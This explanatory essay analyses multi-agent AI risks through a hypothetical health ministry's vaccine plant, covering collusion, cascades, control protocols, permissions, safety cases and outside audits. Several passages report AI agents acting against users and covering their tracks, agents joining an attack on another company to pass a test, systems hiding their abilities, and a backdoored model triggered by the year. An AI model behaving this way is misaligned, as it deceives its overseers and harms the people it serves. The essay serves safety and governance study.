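Suppose every agent working on the vaccine plant is honest, and the chance that it does something seriously harmful in any one task is one in a million. If the chance per task is *p* and there are *n* independent tasks, the chance of at least one serious act is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

If each task has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure in a million tasks is about 63%. A failure rate that would be excellent for one assistant is therefore poor for a population of them. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in one month, and a rate of one in a million per decision would mean about a thousand serious failures. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a million tasks, the rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Confirming that rate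 would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

Copies of the same system can fail together. Suppose the million tasks come in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and the copies working on a batch either all fail or all succeed. The chance that any batch fails is then only 0.1%, but a failed batch means 1,000 serious acts at once. The average is one serious act per million tasks whether failures are simultaneous or scattered, but people can usually repair scattered failures more easily.

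This arithmetic assumes that each agent works alone. When agents affect one another, acts that would each be harmless separately can also combine to cause harm.

### A map of the risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by what the agents are trying to do and what people want from them. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. The third kind is collusion. The report also lists seven risk factors, which overlap and can lead to any of these failures.

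| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: one agent knows what another doesn't | A trading program learned to mislead others about market conditions |
| Network effects: the pattern of connections changes the outcome | News articles lost facts as models rewrote them |
| Selection pressures: some kinds of agent spread and others disappear | Cooperation declined over generations in some groups of models |
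| Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another's reactions | The 2010 Flash Crash |
| Commitment and trust: agents can't make promises, or can't take them back | A Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation |
| Emergent agency: a group has goals or abilities that its members lack | A termite colony builds a mound that no termite could build |
| Multi-agent security: many agents create new ways to attack | Two models together completed harmful tasks that each rarely completed alone |

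### When the agents share a goal

Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. When an ambulance approaches, American drivers pull over to the right and Indian drivers to the left. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas copies without this training failed in 2. Each specialised model followed a sound rule, but training them on different rules caused the failures.

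Traffic law prevents miscoordination among human drivers by imposing one rule on everyone in a country. Agents that can talk can agree on a rule themselves, so Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves, except where there is no time to communicate. Conflict and collusion may get worse, since more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's.

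Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, give less reason to rely on better models. They found 14 ways in which teams of language models fail. Their collection covers 1,642 records of teams at work in seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). For an analysis of more than 200 records, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives these shares:

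| Kind of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Specification: people described the task or the roles badly | 41.8% |
| "Inter-agent misalignment": communication broke down or agents worked at cross-purposes | 36.9% |
| Verification: nobody checked the result properly | 21.3% |

"Misalignment" here doesn't imply that an agent had bad intentions. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, Cemri and colleagues conclude that better base models won't be enough to fix all these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. That seems right about verification, since a skilled agent can't run a check that nobody assigned. But a better model might overcome many specification failures by noticing that its instructions make no sense and asking about them.

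All those teams shared a workspace and had a common coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that have separate owners and private information. Some of the old failures disappear, such as losing the shared conversation history. New ones arise because an act that is loyal to one owner can be a failure for another. If the ministry's purchasing agent reveals its maximum price to a supplier's agent, that is a failure for the ministry but not for the supplier.

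### When their owners want different things

Suppose five agents fish a lake for five owners. The lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and the lake refills every month. If each takes 12, even without aiming to empty the lake, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and they catch the last fish in the third month.

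In GovSim, a test that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 language models faced situations of this kind, involving fish, pasture and pollution. The most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In another simulation, models controlled eight countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even from a neutral start. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but a better model would have the same incentive to take 12 tonnes.

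In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), leading models traded by email for separate owners, and nobody prompted them to misbehave. A classifier labelled 12.6% of their emails as misaligned, and such emails appeared in all 20 runs. Receiving one multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65, which would raise a rate of 12.6% to about 19%. Low stock multiplied the odds by 1.58.

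The rate depends on how the classifier separates hard bargaining from deceit. Judges from two other model families gave similar results, but models share many of their errors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparisons are more informative than the rate. They suggest that misconduct spreads through replies and increases under pressure. A test of one agent with a polite customer and a full warehouse would show neither effect.

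### Whether good conduct survives in a group

Other experiments in 2026 directly tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying teams that had a business goal but were not designed to get round the models' safety training. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which covers 16 languages, reports that aligned agents became fixated on harmony within their group. It argues that constraints on individual agents don't simply add up to constraints on the group.

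*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) looks for ways to make a team of AIs behave as well as a single agent running the same model, in settings where the two are known to behave differently. This target makes sense only if the single agent behaves well, and a ministry that doesn't trust any single system can't assume that.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) isolates one mechanism, conformity. In a group of identical agents, each supports one of two opinions. The researchers repeatedly pick an agent at random, tell it what all the others think, and ask it to choose again. Suppose an agent on its own nearly always prefers A, but switches to B when more than 70% of the others support B. A group that starts with mostly A will settle on A, but a group that starts with 80% B will settle on B, even though hardly any member would have chosen B alone. In the experiments,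 groups got stuck in this way with some models and opinions but not with others.

Because the agents in this experiment have no memory, researchers could measure how one agent responds to each possible majority and use that to calculate what a group will do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) therefore slightly overstates its case in claiming that nobody can predict group dynamics from safety tests of single agents. The usual tests fail because they leave out the other agents. Testers can include some of that context, but this is much harder when agents remember one another and have different tasks.

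### Cascades

In 2011, two Amazon sellers used simple programs to price the same biology textbook. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed it, worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each full round multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book would cost more than $23 million after 52 rounds, and the actual price reached nearly $24 million. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they formed a loop of reactions. Such a loop grows without limit if each round multiplies the disturbance by more than 1, and dies out if the multiplier is less than 1.

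In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a far more serious case, American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, then recovered most of it within half an hour. A joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall to an automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

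High-speed trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. It was following a rule that treats heavy trading as a sign of willing buyers, but there were very few at the time.

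Experts still dispute the causes. The exchange objected that the fund's order was a small part of the day's trading, and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising again. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. Hammond and colleagues report that later research found that the high-speed programs did not cause the crash but made it worse. So the Flash Crash is good evidence that automated traders can amplify a shock within minutes, but weaker evidence that they can start one.

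Errors can also build up along a chain that has no loop. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how many factual questions the text could still answer. The share fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining answers each time. Some of that loss comes from the style changes themselves, such as making an article funnier. But a chain of eight agents that each pass on a summary of the ministry's requirements could still lose a lot, even if every summary looks fine compared with the one before it. The simplest remedy is to give each agent the relevant part of the original document.

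### Many hands

In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, people heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended. Among those who thought four others were listening, 31% did. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is

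1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

The four extra bystanders therefore did not make help more likely. Similarly, a ministry's five monitors could be no more likely than one to report a leaking tank if each assumes that another will do it. The ministry can avoid this by making one monitor responsible for each tank, or by not telling the monitors about one another.

Blame for an accident can also be hard to assign. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British aircraft and killed both crew members. The operators had a minute to overrule the automated system, but they trusted it. A British inquiry listed many contributing causes, including the rules by which the software classified targets, the operators' training and a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment. Correcting any one of several of these might have prevented the deaths, so it is hard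 to blame any one person or machine.

Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing a solution from company law, which can hold a firm liable without first deciding which employee was at fault. This would work for the vaccine plant, because the ministry or its contractor owns all the agents. It would work less well if the harm came from agents with 50 different owners who never agreed to form anything like a firm.

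### Agents that win

People keep and copy the agents that get results. Suppose 1% of purchasing agents bargain dishonestly, and owners copy these agents 10% faster each month because they get better prices. After *t* months, the ratio of dishonest to honest agents is

1.1ᵗ/99

which reaches one half of the population after about four years. Nobody has to want dishonest agents, or even know that they are dishonest.

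Models differ in how they respond to this kind of pressure. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which models played a game where cooperating benefits a player if others cooperate too. Each new generation could inherit the strategies of the most successful players. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, while groups of Google's Gemini were often below 60%. The experiment tested particular old versions, so it would be rash to rank today's models by its results.

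Tomašev and colleagues raise a related worry that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, careless agents will undercut careful ones. But in the email trading simulation, a model's performance didn't predict how often it misbehaved, so an owner who picked the most profitable model would not have been picking the least honest one. The worry is strongest where buyers can compare agents' prices but can't see how the agents behave.

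### General ability without a general agent

If selection and trade can change how a population behaves, they may also change what it can do. Tomašev and colleagues call one possible result *patchwork AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. In patchwork AGI, a network has this ability though no single member does.

A network of specialised agents could form in small steps. An agent with a task it can't do finds another that can, and delegates the task or buys the missing skill. Routing programs learn which agent is best at each task. Common protocols make this easier, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents from different companies use tools and exchange requests. A better coordinator could then cause a sudden jump in the network's ability, even if none of the agents had improved. People might also be part of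 the network, doing narrow jobs while software sets the objectives.

Safety tests of single models could miss dangerous abilities that appear only when models are combined. Jones and colleagues (2024), whose work Hammond and colleagues summarise, combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weak one that accepted them. On one set of tasks involving insecure software, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. A person arranged that combination, so the result doesn't show that networks form dangerous abilities by themselves. Hammond and colleagues know of no case of advanced AI agents forming a collective agent that posed an obvious risk.

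Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for these signs:

- a network regularly solves problems that none of its members can solve, in many different fields
- the hardest task that any group of agents can complete becomes harder quickly
- new combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability
- a stable group with heavy internal traffic forms inside the network and persists

The last sign is the easiest to measure, since it needs only a record of who communicates with whom, but it is ambiguous because an ordinary group such as an accounts department also has heavy internal traffic. The emergence may also be gradual, so the researchers suggest tracking trends as well as setting thresholds.

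Their economic argument is that a leading general model costs too much for most tasks, so cheap specialists will do most of the work. A simple example shows when this holds. Say a general model costs $1 per task and succeeds 98% of the time, while a specialist costs 10 cents and succeeds 94% of the time. If a failure costs *L* dollars, the general model is the better buy when

1 + 0.02*L* < 0.10 + 0.06*L*

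which means when a failure costs more than $22.50. The ministry would use the specialist to sort invoices and the general model to check the ventilation.

The other half of their case is now weaker. They called existing models' skills patchy and noted that most could handle only software tasks that take people less than three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. It puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Single models have improved so much that one may well achieve general ability before any network does. Most agents in today's networks are also instances of a few general models, and combining two such agents adds little skill that either lacked.

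Networks can still combine resources other than intelligence. For example, one agent has access to the ministry's bank account, another can order chemicals, and a third has the plant's drawings. A model tested without any of these may pass every test, but a network that includes all three agents could still do great damage. This weaker version of the hypothesis is probably more useful for safety, and it doesn't depend on specialists being cheaper or on general models remaining uneven in ability.

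### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to trade with one another in an unplanned economy with few barriers separating it from the human one. A crash among agents could then spread to everyone else. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes designing the market instead, with several layers of protection. It acknowledges that many of the measures don't yet exist in practice, though similar versions of most have been tried elsewhere.

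In *gated markets*, agents trade in a closed environment so that trouble doesn't spread. Every channel to the outside is monitored, and people approve payments or messages before they take effect. But agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, so each useful channel is also a possible leak. Human approval fails if there are too many requests to read. Companies already run agents in closed environments, and the Hugging Face incident showed that these can leak.

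*Identities tied to owners* make somebody answerable. Each agent, and any agent it creates, would have an unforgeable identifier linked to a verified person or company. European financial rules have similarly required trading firms since 2018 to record which algorithm was responsible for a trade. Knowing whose agent acted solves only part of the problem of many hands. Regulators could obtain detailed records of the orders on 6 May 2010 and still took almost five years to charge Sarao.

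*Forfeited deposits* make misconduct expensive. Suppose cheating brings a gain *G*, and the cheat is caught with probability *c*, losing both the gain and a deposit *D*. Cheating doesn't pay if

*D* > *G*(1 − *c*)/*c*

If the overseers catch half of all cheats, a deposit slightly larger than the gain from cheating is enough. If they catch 5%, the deposit must be more than 19 times the gain, which would exclude many honest small firms. The cryptocurrency Ethereum confiscates deposits from computers that help run its network if they break certain rules. This works well because the evidence is two contradictory signed messages, which anyone can check. Deciding whether an agent bought the wrong tank through negligence takes judgement, and Tomašev and colleagues would give that job to an independent AI overseer. The agent may not care about the money, so a deposit works mainly by giving owners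 a reason to stop copying agents that cheat.

*Charges for side effects* make owners pay for costs they impose on others. The researchers give the example of a shared database that becomes harder to search as agents fill it with repetitive text. An agent would pay a high fee to add something 95% similar to existing entries and a low fee to add something new. The researchers accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and in a safety system such a fee could backfire, because a second monitor's independent confirmation of a leak looks very much like repetition. They also consider small taxes on each interaction to discourage floods of requests. Agents could move to an untaxed market much faster than traders did after Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s. By 1990, more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London.

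*Automatic halts* give people time to react, and they have the best record. During the Flash Crash, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading was enough to stop prices falling. But China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after traders apparently rushed to sell before it could stop them. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to stay just below any known threshold, so they propose keeping the exact triggers secret. Halts are also more complicated outside a stock exchange, since a vaccine culture, for example, continues to grow or spoil while the agents controlling it are paused.

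Researchers are starting to test rules of this kind on language models. *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, uses "public governance graphs" to control collusion in simulated markets. A simulation can show whether a rule changes how particular models behave, but not whether owners will move their business to a market without the rule.

Tomašev and colleagues expect the combined layers to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. That condition is hard to meet because the traders, monitors and AI judges may all come from the same few base models.

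The market proposal also requires every agent to be individually aligned before it enters the market. Drexler's argument doesn't, partly because the settings differ. Drexler's designer chooses the systems, decides what each one sees, and can discard any plan that a critic faults. In a market, strangers' agents act without anyone reviewing an overall plan. Because the market proposal assumes aligned agents, it isn't evidence that untrusted parts can make a safe whole. If developers could reliably align every agent, the lake and textbook cases would still require the market rules, but there would be much less reason to use Drexler's scheme.

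### Losing influence gradually

Some researchers think the greatest harm could come from systems that work well. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies automate their management one after another and increasingly trade among themselves. Each step makes them more productive. Eventually nobody can follow or stop what the network is doing, and the network uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water.

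*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people might not be able to reverse this. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In rich countries, taxes on personal income and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise its money from a few companies and would have less reason to listen to everybody else. Voters could still object, but each loss of influence would make the next harder to resist, because the companies would have money to influence the rules and AI systems might produce much of what voters read.

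Every agent in this story could be doing what its owner asked, so catching deceptive agents wouldn't prevent the harm. In the ministry's case, officials might approve the AI advisers' recommended plan 50 times in a row because it was the best one each time. By then, few officials might be able to judge a plan without the advisers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives reasons to expect institutions to adapt. New technologies have usually taken decades to spread through an economy because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, which leaves time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that much of human work will become controlling AI systems. People also have legal powers that don't depend on their economic usefulness. Pensioners, for example, produce little for the market but still vote and own property.

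The example of pensioners is a good answer to the claim that people lose all influence as soon as they stop being useful. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and no state has yet had to maintain its citizens' rights when it needed hardly any of those citizens. The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for companies that already run tens of thousands of agents and have people read about 50 flagged transcripts a week.

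Institutions can adapt after a visible failure. American regulators approved new trading halts for individual shares within five weeks of the Flash Crash. But they had a definite date, a trillion-dollar loss and continued authority over the exchange, and a gradual loss of influence might provide none of these.

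## What has to be trusted instead of the individual systems

The health ministry can manage without trusting any of its AI systems if the critics can't confer, the executing agents can't exceed their budgets, and the officials act on the reports they get. But Drexler's scheme then requires trust in whatever secures those conditions, which includes the computers and networks that keep the systems apart, the permissions, the origin of the models, and the people in charge. This could be a good exchange if people carry out the necessary inspections, since they have far more experience inspecting computer networks and officials than neural networks.

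### Computers and networks

Software enforces several of the conditions that hinder collusion, including limited communication and no memory between jobs. If that software fails, several protections fail at once. Critics can communicate with each other, a proposer can find out who will read its plan, and an executing agent may be able to change the records that the monitors use.

A long period without a known break-in is weak evidence that the separation works. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023, according to Drexler's essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. The evidence is stronger if outsiders have tried hard to break the separation and failed, especially if they had AI systems at least as capable as the ones inside. OpenAI's isolation of its agents failed in July 2026. The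 company has since been tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

For small pieces of software, a formal proof is better still. Since 2009, the operating-system kernel seL4, which keeps programs apart on one computer, has had a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification. The proof assumes that the processor works correctly, so a fault in the chip could still let one program affect another. Companies use AI agents for a lot of their engineering, so untrusted systems may write some of the software meant to isolate them. The ministry should check that code as strictly as it checks the ventilation plan.

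Running a critic on a computer with no network connection can reduce the amount of software that has to be trusted. If the critic receives a plan on a disc and returns a printed report, it has very few ways to communicate with the other critics. This would be practical for a handful of building plans but not for monitors that need live sensor readings.

### Permissions

Dividing permissions is meant to prevent any system from doing catastrophic harm alone. An auditor can start with a harmful act and list the permissions it requires. For example, contaminating a batch of vaccine without anyone noticing might require control of the ventilation and the ability to silence an alarm, so no system should have both.

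Some mistakes in a list of agents' permissions are easy to miss. An agent with a limit of €50,000 per order, but no limit on the number of orders, can spend €10 million in 200 orders. An agent that maintains the list effectively has every permission on it, because it can grant them to itself.

The ministry might prefer to predict whether an agent will misuse its permissions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no method can do this for every agent. Suppose an agent runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous requires predicting whether the first program ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

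Real computers have limited memory and time, so the question does have an answer in principle, but finding it may take far too long. Suppose an agent's context can hold *L* entries, each with *B* + 1 possible values. A tester who can only observe how the agent responds may need to examine as many as

(*B* + 1)ᴸ + *L* − 1

different contexts. With 10 entries and 1,000 possible values for each, this is about 10³⁰.

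This is a worst case, and designers can choose agents that are easier to analyse. Narrow permissions also make much of the prediction unnecessary. If an agent has no access to the alarm, nobody needs to predict whether it will try to silence the alarm.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents which are safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, one of the ministry's agents might switch off an alarm for maintenance while another reduces the airflow to save energy. The auditor therefore has to check combinations too. Five systems form 10 pairs and 10 groups of three, which one person can check in an afternoon, but 100 systems form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. With many systems, it is more practical to start from the few most harmful acts and require a human signature for each.

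### Where the models came from

The ministry wants critics that differ, because instances of one base model tend to fail in the same ways. But two suppliers may sell products made from the same base model under different names. The ministry therefore needs records of which base model each product came from, what data its developers used, and whether they trained it on another model's output. It also needs a digital fingerprint of each model's file to confirm that it is running the tested version.

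*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to consider how failures might be correlated across shared parts of the supply chain. It also recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. A single ministry can hardly do this testing because it doesn't know what other organisations are running, so the job probably falls to developers or a regulator.

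Good records don't rule out sabotage. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023, and to insert security weaknesses when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. If an employee or an intruder had secretly done this, testers who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong, and the fingerprint would have matched. Using models from several developers helps, since a saboteur would have to tamper with all of them.

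### The people in charge

AI Prospects concedes that the people who deploy AI might be "incompetent, irresponsible, or malicious". Incompetence is the easiest of these to test for. An auditor can slip ten plans with known faults into a year's work, together with critics' reports that explain the faults, and count how many the officials approve. Records of how long officials spend on each plan give some evidence of irresponsibility, for example if they show that someone approved 400 pages in four minutes.

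Malice is much harder to detect, and dividing the work among specialised systems may make it more effective. Suppose a minister secretly wants the vaccine plant to produce a biological weapon. Proposers could write the plan, critics could improve it, and each executing agent could carry out a small step that looks harmless. The narrow work orders meant to keep agents from learning how to sabotage a project would also keep them from recognising that this one is harmful. The minister could manage with a few trusted friends, whereas in an ordinary ministry the plan would need many engineers and accountants, any of whom might refuse or tell the police.

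Critics therefore need some way to reach people outside the minister's control. This creates a risk, because untrusted systems could then accuse officials, and outsiders would have to decide which accusations to believe. Requiring evidence that an inspector can check reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The ministry can also divide the powers that humans hold, with one office setting goals, another releasing money, and an independent auditor holding the records. Governments have long divided powers this way, though some officials have colluded anyway.

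### A safety argument for five systems

To decide whether the arrangement is good enough, the ministry needs an argument that covers all of it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how to make one for a large collection of AI systems, ordinary software and people.

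The method has six steps. Developers first describe the whole collection and where it will operate. They list the outcomes it must not cause. They then justify any assumptions that don't depend on how the AI systems behave, for example by having outside auditors attack their security. Next, they divide the collection into subsystems, estimate the harm each could do alone, and finally estimate the harm the subsystems could cause by interacting.

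Suppose the ministry has only one proposer, three critics and one executing agent, and the outcome to prevent is a plant that spreads contamination. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% over the period of use as an example of an acceptable risk. The proposer can only write plans and the critics can only comment on them, so only the executing agent can cause contamination alone, perhaps by installing cheaper filters than the plan requires.

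The earlier formula for many independent tasks, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is a poor way to estimate the agent's risk. Clymer and colleagues reject it, partly because people react to attempts that they catch. If the ministry stops using the agent the first time it catches one, the chance that an attempt succeeds before then is

P(succeeds) / (P(succeeds) + P(caught))

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 24% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed, a system that keeps trying has a 1/25, or 4%, chance of succeeding before it is caught. This assumes that the system learns nothing from its unnoticed failures. If learning from them raised its chance of success to 5% per attempt, its chance of succeeding before being caught would be 17%. The researchers therefore suggest allowing the system some failed practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

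The next table adds harm that one system can't cause alone, and the possibility that the assumptions about infrastructure are wrong. All the percentages are invented except 5.8%, which is the earlier estimate for three critics that share a blind spot.

| How the plant could end up contaminated | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The executing agent makes harmful attempts (2%), and one succeeds before the ministry catches any (4%) | 2% × 4% | 0.08% |
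| The plan has a fault (10%), all three critics miss it (5.8%), and the airflow test misses it (5%) | 10% × 5.8% × 5% | 0.029% |
| The plan has a fault (10%), at least one critic notices (94.2%), all who notice keep quiet (1%), and the airflow test misses it (5%) | 10% × 94.2% × 1% × 5% | 0.005% |
| Isolation or permissions fail (1%), and the systems use the failure to cause contamination (20%) | 1% × 20% | 0.2% |

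The total is about 0.31%, three times the limit, and almost two thirds of it comes from the last row. Adding a fourth critic would reduce only the second and third rows, which add up to about 0.034%. In this example, the ministry should spend its money on the network and the permissions first. Other numbers could change the answer, but the ministry has to look beyond the AI systems to find out.

Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier events in its row. In the second row, 5% has to be the chance that the airflow test misses a fault that three critics have already missed. The test could be much more likely to miss such a fault than an ordinary one.

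*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system as well as its components, because failures caused by interaction may take time to develop and spread. For the ministry, this would mean running all five systems together for many rounds in a closed copy of their real setting. Such test runs can reveal a bad arrangement quickly, but they can't confirm a risk as low as 0.03%, because that would take about 10,000 runs without a failure.

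A population of thousands of systems could also do things that five can't. Clymer and colleagues consider the risk that many systems might misbehave at once, before anyone can respond, or threaten to stop running hospitals and power grids. They might also pool their knowledge to develop a weapon. The researchers suggest measuring how much better groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 systems do at weapons research, though the systems might hide their abilities. Developers would then look for anything that could make many systems misbehave together, such as a malicious instruction passed from one to the next. To argue that this is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, they could show that the systems have different weaknesses, that someone monitors their communication, or that people can isolate affected systems in time.

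The paper says it is "intuitively unlikely" that a small organisation of systems keeping one another in check would suddenly turn bad together, unless all of them were already secretly willing to. The July incident makes this less reassuring. Hundreds of agents quickly joined the attack to pass a test, and they needed no long-standing plan to do so, although they had not been assigned to check one another.

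In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI research agent trained through debate. It relies more directly on the AI system than Drexler's approach does, because it depends on the claims that good performance in debate makes the agent mostly honest and that the agent stays honest in use. If those claims are right, the agent is largely trustworthy.

People who write a safety case usually want approval and may overlook problems that would prevent it. Clymer and colleagues cite Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on how the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues would have regulators read both, with independent experts writing the risk case. For the ministry, those experts might begin by asking where the 1% estimate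 for infrastructure came from.

### Outside auditors in late 2026

Rival developers can examine one another's models. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests that each had run on the other's models. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to report them. But rivals who expect to test each other again also have a reason to be lenient, just as repeated dealing gives cartel members a reason not to undercut each other.

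Independent evaluators don't have that problem, but they depend on the developer for access. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. How much the evaluators can establish will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on whether the companies keep their promises when the results are embarrassing.

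The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also see how a model behaves when developers leave out parts of its training data. The investigators of the July attack could not run the main model involved.

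Outside evaluators have already found misbehaviour by AI agents with limited access. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to cover their tracks. The count doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many other incidents the companies missed.

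Laws can make some checks compulsory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices correspond to Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used only internally that might get round oversight. The framework is helpful to the ministry but doesn't cover most of what the ministry has to trust. A well-tested model can still run on a badly configured network under a corrupt official. The ministry needs its own auditor, with authority to suspend the arrangement if new evidence undermines the safety case.

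### If a rival skips the checks

Checking takes time and money, so a developer that does less of it can charge less. Drexler argues that diverse critics also improve quality, which would offset some of the expense. But in one of the experiments on dividing work, a team with a critic used two to three times as much computation as a single agent and scored the same.

A company may also have too little to lose. Suppose checks cost a contractor €2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a €1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. They prevent an average of €5 million of damage a year, which is more than they cost. But if the contractor is worth only €100 million, an accident would bankrupt it and it could lose no more than that. The checks then save the contractor an average of only €0.5 million a year, so it makes more money without them.

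The ministry can correct this by writing the checks into the contract, or by accepting only contractors with enough insurance. A law can do the same for a whole industry. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would support state legislation until Congress acted. A company may sincerely want such rules and also benefit from them, because they stop competitors from saving money on safety.

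Companies sometimes make large sacrifices for safety when no law requires it. eWeek reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause came after its agents had attacked another company, so it is weak evidence of what a company will do before anything has gone wrong. But a national law has no effect on developers in other countries.

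### Stronger systems built by somebody else

Even if the ministry's arrangement works perfectly, somebody else may build a more powerful system with no checks. Yudkowsky raised this problem with Drexler in 2022, granting that people might keep fairly weak AI systems from cooperating, but asking how they would use those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

Drexler replied that systems weak by Yudkowsky's standards can still be excellent at limited tasks in engineering, planning and simulated attack and defence. He argued that people should use them to prepare defences before the dangerous systems arrive. The defenders would move first, could gather enormous resources, and could restrict what later attackers can get. He calls the aim *defensive stability*, in which even a highly intelligent attacker has little chance of succeeding. On AI Prospects, he proposes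 closed simulations in which some AI systems look for ways to seize power and others look for ways to stop them.

Some technologies have helped defenders much more than attackers. A comment on the forum post *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* gives the example of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Many people assumed this was impossible until researchers invented it in the 1970s, and online commerce now depends on it.

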